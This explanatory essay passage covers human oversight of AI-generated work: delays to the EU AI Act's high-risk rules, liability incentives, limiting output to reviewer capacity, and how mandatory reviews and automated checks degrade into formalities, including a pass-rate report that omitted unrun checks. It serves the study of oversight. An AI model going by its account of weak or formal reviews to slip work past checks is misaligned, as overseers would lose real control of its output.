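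These rules don't apply yet because an amendment postponed the high-risk obligations in July 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The amendment delayed them partly because the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow.

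Article 14 covers the competence of human overseers and their power to intervene, but sets no minimum time for each decision. A bank could train its overseers well and still give them 30 seconds per loan application. The article also does little for oversight inside AI laboratories. Writing code isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, so the article doesn't require anyone to review code an agent writes for a laboratory's own research.

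### Liability for unchecked output

Liability lets a company choose how to check AI work but makes the company pay for more of any resulting harm. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability to make releasing unverified AI work less profitable.

In the earlier example, a $20 check saved the company only $12, because the company bore $1,000 of the loss from each error and outsiders bore $2,000. The check pays for itself once the company's share reaches about $1,670, so the law would have to make the company pay about a third of the outsiders' losses on average. If only a quarter of victims could trace the harm to the company and win their case, the company would still skip the check.

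Liability is strongest for harm that people notice quickly and can trace, such as a faulty update that deletes their files. It is weaker when a security flaw surfaces years later, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

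Holding volunteers liable for their software would be a poor remedy, because they might stop giving it away. Catalini and colleagues also want governments to fund verification tools as public goods. Funding shared tests, or people to confirm vulnerability reports, would suit open-source projects better than liability.

### Slowing production to match checking

The most direct way to keep human coverage is to accept only as much work as people can check. The invented company has 600 changes a week but time for only 300 half-hour checks. If it accepted only 300 changes, reviewers could check them all properly, and 12 errors a week would escape instead of 42. It would still release 50% more changes than before it adopted AI.

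The company might reasonably refuse to slow down. Releasing the other 300 changes unread lets through 30 more errors. If each error costs the company $1,000, that is $100 per change, and most changes are probably worth more than that to the company. If each error also does $2,000 of harm to outsiders, the total cost is $300 per change, so slowing down makes sense for society in more cases than it does for the company. The company can also give up less output by having its agents spend some of their time making changes smaller and writing tests, which makes each check faster.

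A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues see a risk that this pressure would lead AI laboratories to weaken their audits over time, although laboratories also have a reason to invest in audits, since they want to keep understanding their own work. The researchers think the strongest safeguard is external rules that bind all competitors. Some recent proposals would cap the computing power that laboratories use to make AI more capable, or make them wait before using a new model for AI research. These limits would give reviewers more time but wouldn't require anyone to use it for reviewing. Comprehension audits would tie the pace of development to people's understanding of the work.

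### When a required check becomes a formality

If a rule requires human approval for every change, reviewers can easily comply without reading the changes. If companies respond to legal duties this way, recorded coverage will reach 100% while reviews become less thorough, and the paperwork will make oversight look better than it is.

Ordinary records can show some warning signs, such as approvals that come faster than anyone could read the change, or a review that has never stopped a release. These signs aren't conclusive, because good work also gets approved quickly and seldom needs stopping. The number of review comments is no more reliable once reviewers know that managers are counting, because they can write comments like "looks good" without checking anything.

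Automated checks can become formalities even when no one is lazy. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) follows a developer who said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes", and had known failures recreated to see whether her checks caught them. Even in this careful project, one audit stopped running without raising an alarm, and a report left out checks that had returned no result when calculating its pass rate. If ten of 100 checks had never run and the rest had passed, the report would have shown 100%. An inspector can catch this by asking how many checks were due and counting the missing ones as failures.

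Planting errors is the clearest way to test whether human reviewers approve work out of habit or because their trust is justified. Someone who doesn't depend on the release going ahead should choose the errors and keep the results, since a manager with a deadline could choose only obvious errors.
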